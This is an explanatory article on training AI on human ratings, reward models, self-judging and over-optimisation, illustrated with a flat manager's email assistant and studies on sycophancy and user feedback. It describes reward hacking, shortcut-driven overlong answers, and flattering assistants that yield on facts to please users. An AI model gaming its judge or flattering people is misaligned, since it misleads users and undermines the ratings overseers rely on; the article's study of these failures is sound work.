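# Training AI on human approval and letting it judge its own work

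## What does it mean to train a system on approval and let it judge itself?

Training an AI system on approval means having people mark its answers as good or bad, or pick the better of two, and then adjusting the system to produce more of what they liked. People can't rate everything a busy system produces, so developers usually train a second model to predict their ratings, and that model then supplies most of the ratings. Developers can go further and drop the second model, so that the system grades its own outputs and learns from the grades. It is unclear whether this can keep working once people rate outputs rarely or not at all.

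Suppose an assistant drafts emails for one user, a woman who manages rented flats, and each draft has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A tenant writes that the boiler has failed, the assistant drafts a reply, and the manager reads it and may click a button. Her click is a *user rating*, her expressed reaction to one output. The buttons don't record the *true outcome*, which is whether the reply did its job. Here, that means the tenant learned when the engineer would come and the date was right.

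### How the loop runs

The assistant's core is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). In this kind of training, the model that produces the outputs is called the *policy*. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) defines the policy as the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, given the text so far. Training changes these probabilities, so that after the tenant's name, the assistant becomes a little more likely to continue with an apology and a little less likely to continue with a clause from the lease.

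The first step is to collect ratings. In the simplest case described in *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, a person looks at an input and an output and answers yes or no, much like the thumbs click. Simple formats are easy to collect but carry little information. A thumbs-down on the boiler email doesn't show whether the tone or the date was wrong. The main alternative is to show the manager two drafts of the same reply and ask which is better. Her choice is recorded as a *preference pair*, which consists of the request, the preferred answer and the rejected one. With pairs, people don't have to keep a consistent scoring scale in mind. This matters most when several people rate, because different raters often give similar answers different scores, as Xiao and Zhu point out.

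Next the developer trains a *learned judge*, known technically as a reward model, on the ratings. A common way to build one is to take an existing language model, give it the request and the answer as a single text, and replace its next-token output with a single score. The developer then trains it until its scores agree with people's ratings, using a formula that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. With enough of the manager's clicks to train on, her judge should give high scores to the drafts she would have approved, including drafts she will never read.

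The developer can now use the judge's scores to train the policy. *Fine-tuning* means further training a model that already works, usually on a comparatively small set of examples. In the simplest form, the developer trains the model to imitate only the high-scoring drafts, so it learns nothing from the rejected ones. *Reinforcement learning* uses both high- and low-scoring drafts. The model produces an output and receives a number, called the reward, without anyone having to write a correct answer. The training procedure then makes outputs more likely if their reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. When a learned judge supplies the reward, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

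A judge of this sort is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Past a certain point, training against a proxy can make the true outcome worse even as the score keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*. Suppose the manager's judge has learned that she likes a thank-you in the first line. A policy trained hard enough on that judge's score might write three paragraphs thanking the tenant and never mention the boiler. Developers commonly restrain the policy with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. They usually measure that movement with the *KL divergence*, which compares the two models' output probabilities.

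The manager rates fewer drafts over time, perhaps nearly all of them in the first week and one in fifty by the third month. A missing rating doesn't show what she thought of the draft. She may be content or busy, or she may have gone back to writing the difficult emails herself. The assistant keeps drafting, and the judge can keep scoring the drafts she doesn't rate.

A language model that wasn't built for scoring can also act as the judge, given a suitable *prompt* (instructions in ordinary language). In an example from Xiao and Zhu, a customer writes that an order is several days late and asks for an update on its status. The prompt says that a good reply should be courteous, clear, concise and directly helpful, and asks the model to choose the better of two replies. One apologises and promises that the firm is doing its best. The other tells the customer, more or less, that these things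 happen. The model picks the apology, and its choice goes into the training data just as a person's would. The apology is surely the better reply, but it doesn't tell the customer where the order is, and a preference pair can't record that both replies fell short.

When the model that writes the drafts also grades them, and then trains on its own grades, the arrangement is *self-judging*.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) runs the whole loop on a small scale. A small language model works through 30 new tasks a day, such as buying a product that fits a request in a simulated web shop. After each attempt, a simulated user reacts in words. A judge decides which attempts are worth learning from, and overnight the system fine-tunes an adapter, a small add-on to the model, on those lessons while leaving the base model unchanged. The next day's work starts from the new adapter, so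 a bad lesson from Monday affects Tuesday's attempts, and Tuesday night's lessons come from those attempts. Using simulated users limits what the study can show about real customers, but it lets the experimenter log the true outcome of every task, which the maker of an email assistant could hardly do.

### Where the idea comes from

Training programs on human approval began well before large language models. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced the TAMER framework, in which a person watched a program play Tetris or drive a simulated car out of a valley, and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program used these presses to build a model that predicted how much the trainer would approve of each possible move, then made the move with the highest prediction. It treated praise as feedback on recent moves, not on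 the eventual score. The model didn't change when the trainer pressed neither key, since the trainer might have looked away or given up.

Nine people trained Tetris players this way, and at least a quarter of them could not program. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone knew of no program that had learned so quickly, though the best slower programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. From then on, most of the agents chose moves using a fixed model of their trainer's feedback. This is an early case of a learned judge staying in use after the human rater has stopped, and it is mild because the program only used the model to choose moves and did not train on the model's judgments.

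Eight years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to neural networks and much longer training runs. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, which took them three to five seconds. Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted and learned from the rewards the judge predicted. The second chose pairs of clips from that behaviour and sent them to a person, and the third refitted the judge to all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the judge scored the rest.

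In the simulated robot tasks, the method worked nearly as well with 700 human comparisons as training on the real reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent still failed to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. The most telling result was a backflip, which is hard to describe in a hand-written formula. The researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do one and land upright in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons.

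Training on approval is appealing partly because people can often recognise a good result that they could neither define nor produce. The manager of the flats could not write down the rules for a tactful reply about arrears, just as the researchers could not write the equation for a backflip. Human comparisons are also fairly cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to reward directly. Some outputs are also too expensive to check. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a very long document, in which even an expert would struggle to spot every inconsistency without an exhaustive review. Kongsilp adds that a model on a phone or laptop that learns from its own daily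 work would not need to send the user's interactions anywhere.

### Who judges, and whether the judge changes

A developer can fit a separate judge once and then *freeze* it, so that no later training changes its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the email case, a judge fitted to the clicks from spring still scores drafts by the same standard in autumn. Kongsilp proposes an unusual frozen judge, a second small model that reads the user's request, next move and words, but not the assistant's work or the result. It then returns one of four scores or abstains. Because this judge is separate and frozen, the assistant's nightly training cannot alter the grading. However, it needs the user to keep reacting, whereas a frozen judge that scores drafts directly could run for months without her feedback.

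Freezing the judge can make training go wrong. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried fitting the judge only to comparisons from the beginning of training. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. A program with access to the game's real score supplied the comparisons in these tests, so careless raters can't explain the failure. The comparisons covered only early play, and once the agent reached other situations, the judge captured only part of what mattered there.

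Their main method therefore used a *refreshed* judge, a separate model that kept receiving new comparisons of the policy's current behaviour. The system could ask for comparisons less often as training went on, about half as often after twice as many steps. For the email assistant, the manager would answer a handful of questions a month and the developer would refit the judge to her answers, so that it kept up with her standard as it changed. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers expect more for the same praise as an agent improves. If they were right, a thumbs-up from January doesn't mean the same thing as one from June, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give the older one.

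In self-judging, the same model does the work and grades it. In the version that Kongsilp tests, the model reviews its own steps and what it bought, without seeing the user's reaction, and decides whether the attempt should become a lesson. This keeps costs low because it needs neither a second model nor a person. But training that changes the model's drafts can also change its grading, because both depend on the same parameters. If a week of lessons makes the email assistant wordier, the wordier model decides whether the next long draft is good enough. An AI judge can also be a separate model whose parameters never change, and the prompt about the late order would work just as well with one.

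### The three gaps

A person's rating can differ from what they would want on reflection. For example, the manager approves a warm, fluent reply at the end of a long day, then discovers a week later that it promised the tenant a repair date no engineer had agreed to. A policy trained on such ratings can learn *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because flattery also gets approval. A better judge would not help, because even a perfect one would predict the manager's mistaken approval.

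The judge's score can also differ from the person's rating. The judge has a limited number of reactions to go on, and reactions are easy to misread. For example, the first version of Kongsilp's frozen judge scored warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9. If the judge were only used to measure outputs, such an error would not change them, but in training the policy moves towards whatever scores well. *Reward hacking* means scoring well with a judge by means that do not serve the purpose of the task. A *false acceptance* is a judge's approval of an output that failed. It can start with a misreading by the judge or with a person who approved the failure, and in a nightly loop either kind trains the model to repeat the failure.

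Finally, the judge can *drift*, meaning that its standard, or the behaviour it rewards, gradually moves away from what the person would endorse. A frozen judge keeps its parameters, but the drafts it grades may look less and less like the ones it learned from, and its grades won't reflect any real change in what the manager wants. A refreshed judge follows her new ratings, which is good if she has changed her mind but not if she has only grown tired of reading closely. A self-judging model can shift with every round of training on its own grades, and once the manager stops rating drafts, there are no new ratings to check the shift against.

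## What does a thumbs-up tell you about an answer?

The manager of the flats might click thumbs-up on a draft because it is accurate, because she likes its tone, or because it takes her side against a tenant. She might also be relieved to have dealt with the matter, or just be polite, as people are when they thank an assistant that has failed at a task. The button records the same click whatever her reason, so a developer who trains on her clicks is assuming that she makes most of them because the drafts are good.

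### What users notice and a model judge misses

The main argument for user ratings is that they come from the people the system serves. A paid annotator following a guideline can tell whether an email to a tenant is courteous, but only the manager who asked for it knows that the tenant has already written twice or that the engineer doesn't work on Fridays.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much users' written complaints, rather than clicks, help a model correct its answers. The researchers took answers to 500 hard questions, many of them about software or mathematics, and had a language model plant an error in each answer in four different ways. In one example, the model removed the condition from an instruction to delete a database's inactive accounts, so anyone who followed it would delete every account.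 They then asked two models to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of the problem. The stronger model fixed 96 per cent of the errors with the explanation and 86 per cent without it. The explanation raised the weaker model's rate by more than 30 percentage points.

They then did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The stronger model resolved 89 per cent of these with the complaint and 70 per cent without it, and the weaker one 53 and 26 per cent. These figures are rougher, because a model decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24.)

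The researchers also asked a strong model to judge which of the two revisions was better. In real conversations where only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34 per cent of cases when the stronger model had written both, and in 54 per cent when the weaker one had. Ties counted as errors, so when the judge failed to pick the better revision, it hadn't always picked the worse one. Revisions made without the complaint contained more changes to tone and formatting, and the judge seemed to favour those changes.

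Models also judged answers less accurately when they needed help to fix the errors themselves. One model picked the repaired answer 88 per cent of the time when it could fix the planted error unaided, but only 72 per cent of the time when it needed the user's explanation to fix it. If this holds more widely, user feedback is most useful in the cases that automatic judges get wrong most often.

A thumbs-down gives much less information than a written complaint. When the simulated user said only that something was wrong, the stronger model fixed about 3 percentage points more errors than it did with no feedback, and the weaker one about 10. That is roughly a third of what they gained from a full explanation. Every answer in this test contained an error, but real users also object to matters of taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then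 says it should be vegan. When they had a model sort complaints from real users, it classified 48 per cent as applying to anyone who asked the same question.

So a thumbs-down is usually good evidence that something went wrong for the person who clicked, and weaker evidence that the answer was bad for other people. An assistant that works only for the manager can use both her personal objections and her general ones, but a company that pools clicks from millions of users has to separate the two, and a click alone gives it almost no information about which kind of objection the user had.

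### Who rates and who stays silent

People choose whether to rate an answer, so rated answers are not a representative sample of all answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Their evidence included a sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They warn that problems may be more common in these interactions than in Claude's interactions overall.

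The mix of rated conversations can also change when nobody's standards have. The kind of conversation that worried the researchers became more common in the rated data over the year, and they weren't sure why. One possible reason they suggest is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users send fewer complaints about those mistakes and other conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Similarly, once the email assistant stops getting dates wrong, most of the manager's thumbs-downs may be about tone. A judge refitted to her recent clicks would then learn a lot about tone and very little about dates.

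Developers also have to decide how to treat drafts that a user doesn't rate. If they count a missing rating as approval, a draft that she gave up on and rewrote is recorded as a success. If they leave out unrated drafts, the judge learns only from drafts that pleased or annoyed her enough to make her click, and its ratings of ordinary drafts are guesses.

Even when people respond, they tend to rate generously. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days to give visitors directions, and asked some of them to rate it out of 7. Scores in the team's earlier field studies had been so high that counting a 5 as positive would have made most conversations a success, so they counted only a 6 or a 7. A developer with a thumbs button can't raise the threshold this way, because mild and strong approval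 are recorded as the same click.

### What people do instead of clicking

Since explicit ratings are scarce and generous, developers also look at behaviour, such as whether the manager sends a draft unchanged. Song and colleagues compared these two sources of evidence using a robot with six settings, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. A learning procedure chose a setting for each visitor, favouring those that had succeeded before but still trying those with little evidence so far. The researchers ran it three times, for about 480 encounters each, and changed only what counted as a success. For the two behavioural measures, team members watched the conversations on a video feed and pressed a button to record success or failure.

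| What counted as success | Setting used most often | Setting with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor gave a rating of 6 or 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50% of encounters) | Normal speed, concise (63%) |
| The visitor said thanks or goodbye | Normal speed, concise (31%) | Normal speed, concise (39%) |
| The visitor spoke at least twice | Slow, concise (42%) | Fast, detailed (60%), just ahead of slow, concise |

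Fast, detailed speech did best when the aim was to keep people talking, but when the aim was a polite ending, the robot tried it eight times without success. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because eight tries is a small number and each run had different visitors. Still, the measures clearly rewarded different things, and it isn't obvious which was closest to giving good directions. For example, a visitor may speak again because she is interested or because she didn't catch the answer.

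A user's next message can be more informative than how long she stays. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found real complaints by having a model search conversations for places where the user repeated a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for clarification. They describe a growing line of work that looks for such remarks without asking users for anything, as in the WildFeedback project of Shi and colleagues, and uses them for training, as Buening and colleagues did in 2026.

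Don-Yehiya and colleagues were responding to a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which suggested that user feedback was mostly noise. In that study, an automatic judge scored answers revised using the feedback lower than answers rewritten from scratch. But in the tests with planted errors, the feedback plainly helped and a judge still often missed the improvement. The judge in the earlier study may have missed improvements too, which is a good reason to distrust its comparison. The tests don't show that training on such remarks works, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the remarks only to revise individual answers.

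There is also a mathematical limit on what behaviour can reveal. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from how well each seems to work. Suppose one style of draft works 60 per cent of the time, and the manager mistakes half of all failures for successes. The style will seem to her to work 80 per cent of the time, because she counts the 60 per cent that worked plus half of the 40 per cent that didn't. In general, if the true success rate is μ, and she perceives a success with probability *u* after a real success and *v* after a real failure, the rate she experiences is *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ).

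Her choices will then follow exactly the same pattern as those of a manager with perfect judgment whose drafts work 80 per cent of the time. Nobody could tell the two managers apart, however much data they had on which drafts she sends. The proof assumes a particular rule for how she learns and a fixed mistake rate. Biechy and colleagues show that if she overlooks failures more often as she grows more confident, a form of confirmation bias, an observer could detect it by making her favourite option fail repeatedly and seeing whether she gives it up. That test works in a mathematical model, but a developer could hardly send tenants bad emails on purpose to run it.

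### Agreement and flattery

People say they want AI to be truthful. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which truthfulness came up more often than any other value. They also cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. Since then, several teams have tested this by having people use flattering and critical assistants.

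*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these tests, which consisted of three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, and each participant read a reply that either agreed with the forum or took the person's side. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In all three, participants rated the replies that took their side 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

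A steady half-point bonus for agreement is small, but it can determine which answer a policy learns from when the answers are similar in quality, as many are during training. A very bad flattering answer would presumably still lose to a very good critical one.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought a person had written it rated the same text about 0.6 points higher. Siding with the participant also raised scores in these experiments, but a warm, chatty style made no significant difference to quality ratings.

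The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, the researchers told one live chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as morally unacceptable. They left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to mark the critical chatbot down. The results therefore show that people prefer support to condemnation, but not whether they prefer flattery to an ordinary answer.

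Naveed and Fain compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one to flatter users gently, and one to flatter them strongly, while the ordinary version had no special instructions. Two hundred people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get comments on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one.

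One reason may be that the ordinary model was already quite agreeable. On one standard test it sided with the user's stated view 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the accurate version and 90 per cent for the strongly flattering one. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

A larger experiment did find a preference for flattery over neutrality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering one got 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third it would have got in an even split. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that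 their choice gave the most useful advice.

The studies' different designs may explain their different results. Each of Naveed and Fain's participants tried only one version, much as the manager sees one draft and clicks a button. The 500 people tried all three versions and chose between them, which is closer to how developers collect preference pairs. Comparing versions side by side may make people more sensitive to flattery, but these studies didn't test that directly.

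### What the rater can check

The manager can judge a draft's tone as she reads it, but she has to open the engineer's calendar to check the repair date and wait to find out whether the email satisfied the tenant. If she clicks straight away, her rating will mostly reflect what she could see at the time.

In Naveed and Fain's accuracy tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version of the assistant to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. The accurate version gave correct answers 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the strongly flattering one 9 per cent. A rater who already knows the answer will notice when the assistant gives way, but one who doesn't will probably feel that she has won the argument.

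People may not be able to tell from their finished work which assistant is more reliable, either. In the email study, people wrote two messages, including a complaint to a property manager about noisy upstairs neighbours, and revised them after comments from the AI. An AI grader that didn't know which version of the AI each person had used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

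People also don't reliably notice when an assistant is flattering them. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the chatbot objective or fair, about as often when it was instructed to take their side as when it wasn't. Someone who believes an opinion is impartial has less reason to discount its praise, so her high rating can be sincere and still be little evidence of the advice's quality.

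Even careful readers can struggle to tell which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted people to compare the pairs of revised answers as a check on their model judge, but a small trial showed that this was too hard. The answers were long, the differences were often tiny, and the topics called for expertise in many fields. A user who clicks after a few seconds is unlikely to judge such answers better than annotators with written instructions and plenty of time, though she may do perfectly well on a short email about a boiler.

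### Liking an answer now and being glad of it later

Some answers please people at first and cause trouble later. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this within a single session. Participants who talked to the chatbot that took their side rated the conversation more highly than those who talked to the critical one, but were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The researchers measured intentions, and didn't follow up to see whether participants acted on them or came to regret it.

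Sharma and colleagues searched real conversations for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if the assistant could lead someone to believe something false, make a moral judgment for them, or take over a decision that ought to reflect their own values. A typical example is a user who asks the assistant to write every line of a romantic exchange and seems to send the lines word for word. In a separate set of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the user could come away with false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

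The researchers found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any type received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. The pattern held across subjects such as relationships and health. This doesn't prove that users liked the disempowering part, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. But if people had found these answers unpleasant, their ratings should have been lower.

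The pattern reversed when users showed signs of having already acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the AI drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it, that the words weren't theirs, or that they should have trusted their own judgment. These conversations had a much lower share of thumbs-ups than average. The comparison is partly circular, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to find these cases. Even so, it fits the explanation that people rate a script highly when it solves their problem and poorly once they have seen the results of using it.

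For the email assistant, the timing of the click matters. A thumbs-up given when the draft appears records whether the manager liked reading it, while one given a week later would also reflect the tenant's reply and whether the engineer came. Most products ask for a rating right away, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could also check in with people later.

Later ratings would still miss some of the harm. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when a user returned to the same conversation and expressed it, and most people who regret a message they sent have no reason to go back and tell the assistant. Some users never become unhappy. Most users who adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement and acted on them, for instance by filing documents or ending relationships, still held those beliefs. Conversations where users adopted such beliefs also had a higher share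 of thumbs-ups than average.

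## How are ratings turned into an automatic judge, and where does it go wrong?

A learned judge uses the manager's past ratings to estimate how she would react to a new draft. The method depends on whether she clicked thumbs up or down or chose between two drafts, and each kind of rating leaves out information the developer would want.

### Predicting a thumbs-up

For thumbs data, the judge is a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that an example belongs to a category. Here the category is "drafts she would mark with a thumbs-up". The model's score for a draft, *s*, can be any number, and the logistic function σ turns it into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

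*p* = σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

where exp(−*s*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*s*. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 2 gives 88 per cent.

Training adjusts the model to reduce its *cross-entropy*, a penalty for giving low probability to what happened. For one draft the penalty is

−[*z* log *p* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *z* is 1 if she clicked thumbs-up and 0 if she didn't, and log is the natural logarithm. If she liked a draft to which the model gave 90 per cent, the penalty is about 0.1. If the model gave it 10 per cent, the penalty is 2.3. Over many drafts, the average penalty is lowest when *p* matches the real frequency, so that about 30 per cent of the drafts scored at 0.3 do get a thumbs-up.

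This gives the developer an absolute score. If every draft of a reply scores 0.02, perhaps the assistant should ask her for more information before trying again. But the score depends on how often people click as well as on how good the draft is, because the chance of a thumbs-up is the chance of any click multiplied by the chance that the click is positive. Suppose a company pools clicks from many users. A plain, accurate reply pleases 80 per cent of readers, but only 2 in 100 rate it. A reply with a joke pleases 40 per cent, and 5 in 100 rate it. If the people who click are typical readers, the plain reply collects 16 thumbs-ups per 1,000 views and the joke collects 20. A classifier trained on thumbs-ups would correctly predict that the joke gets more of them, and a policy trained on the classifier's scores would learn to tell jokes.

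Likes can also be so rare that a classifier has very few examples to learn from. If users like 1 answer in 1,000, a model that always predicts "no like" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless. A common remedy is *upsampling*, which makes liked answers more common in the training data than in real use, for instance by keeping all of them and only a random fraction of the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a judge at Meta trained on conversations of which a tenth had Love reactions. A judge trained on upsampled data learns the frequencies in that data, so the developer has to convert its probabilities back to match real use.

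The conversion is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 1 answer in 1,000 is liked, the real odds are 1 to 999. If the developer upsamples liked answers to 1 in 10, the odds in the training data are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. The odds in every prediction are therefore 111 times too high and have to be divided by 111. A predicted probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 111, or a true probability of about 0.9 per cent. A prediction of 0.9 becomes about 7.5 per cent.

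The correction doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so a developer who only wants the best of several drafts can skip it. She needs it if she adds the probability to other scores or sets a threshold such as "send any draft above 0.5 without asking". Without the correction, that threshold would let through drafts with less than a 1 in 100 chance of being liked.

### Learning from comparisons

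When people choose between two answers, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the difference between the scores fixes the chance of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer with a 1-point lead wins 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 2-point lead wins 88 per cent. In training, the penalty for each comparison is −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)), which pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down when the two are too close or in the wrong order.

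Comparisons avoid much of the problem with clicking habits, because the person must answer either way. They can also show how strong a preference is, since people choose a much better answer more consistently than a slightly better one. But they give no absolute level, so a preference pair can't show that both drafts are bad. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that the scores are fixed only up to an added constant. Adding 100 points to both drafts' scores doesn't change the difference between them, so it doesn't change the prediction. And because both drafts in a pair answer the same request, a score of 3 for a reply about the boiler and 2 for one about rent arrears doesn't show that the boiler reply is better.

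The model also assumes that preferences add up. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, A must beat C 88 per cent of the time. Real choices needn't follow this rule. The manager might choose A over B for its tone, B over C for its accuracy and C over A because it is short. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices, so the judge ends up with the scores that fit them most closely.

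### Shortcuts

Developers usually test a judge on ratings they held back from its training. A judge can pass this test by relying on a *shortcut feature*, a property that accompanied good ratings in the data but didn't make the answers good. Suppose the manager's rated drafts run from 40 to 150 words, and the longer ones tend to get better ratings because they include the repair date. A judge that has learned "longer is better" will predict her ratings well, even on the held-back drafts. Training then pushes the policy towards longer drafts, and soon it writes 600 words to a tenant with no heating. The judge still scores this draft highly because none of the rated drafts were nearly that long, so it had no examples from which to learn that a draft can be too long.

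Gao, Schulman and Hilton also use length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), having seen trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish it from a milder problem, random error in the judge. If a judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, the highest-scoring draft is partly good and partly lucky. When quality and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a draft that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, but quality still rises with the score. Something else must make quality fall as the score rises, and Gao and colleagues expected the cause to be mainly answers unlike any the judge had learned from.

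Judges that write out their reasoning can take shortcuts too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined language models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. In 20 to 30 per cent of the cases where a model chose correctly, its critique was flawed, and for one small model this rose to 44 per cent. These percentages are approximate because another model decided which critiques were sound by comparing them with human ones, and the researchers had checked that method on only 49 examples. In one case, a model compared two explanations of the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and chose the right one for its structure, while the human critic had rejected the other for its historical errors. A judge with only two options can often be right for a bad reason, which hardly ever happened when the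 researchers gave models mathematics problems. Rewarding judges for matching the human critique as well as the human choice made their choices more accurate.

More ratings of the same kind don't necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited data may not be enough if the judge is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. Training gives such a judge the best approximation for the answers in its data, but that approximation is no longer the best once the policy's answers have changed. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), continually adapting the judge to the policy's current answers sped up training and improved the results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that refitting the judge to fresh human ratings also slows over-optimisation,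 though by less each time.

### How far can a policy follow its judge?

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimised further against an imperfect judge. Asking people to rate every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large judge with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" judge, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller judges of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a small judge and scored them with the gold judge.

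The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*. The policy writes *n* answers to a request, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The model's parameters don't change, but a larger *n* means the returned answers differ more from what the model would usually write. The KL divergence measures that difference, and for best-of-n it has an exact formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues worked with *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the true reward, meaning the gold judge's score, followed a simple curve:

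*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*)

Here *R* is the average gain over an answer picked at random, *a* describes how quickly selection increases that gain at first, and *b* describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce it. For example, *a* might be 2 and *b* might be 0.5.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | True reward *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
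| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), which is 2 here. Choosing the judge's favourite from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing it from 6, and choosing it from 24 million is no better than picking an answer at random. The judge's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when to stop.

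The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per request, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. A slightly different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), fitted the results for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so a distance of 4 nats with one method can't be compared with 4 nats with the other.

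Larger judges had a smaller *b*, so a policy could be optimized against them further before quality fell. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. That is a lot of comparisons to collect for the manager's assistant, though her judge would assess only emails to tenants, while the judges in the study learned to assess all kinds of requests. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the judges, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

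More surprisingly, the KL penalty, the usual restraint on a policy in training, worked much like stopping training early in these experiments. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the judge's score but did not improve the policy's answers. The researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings.

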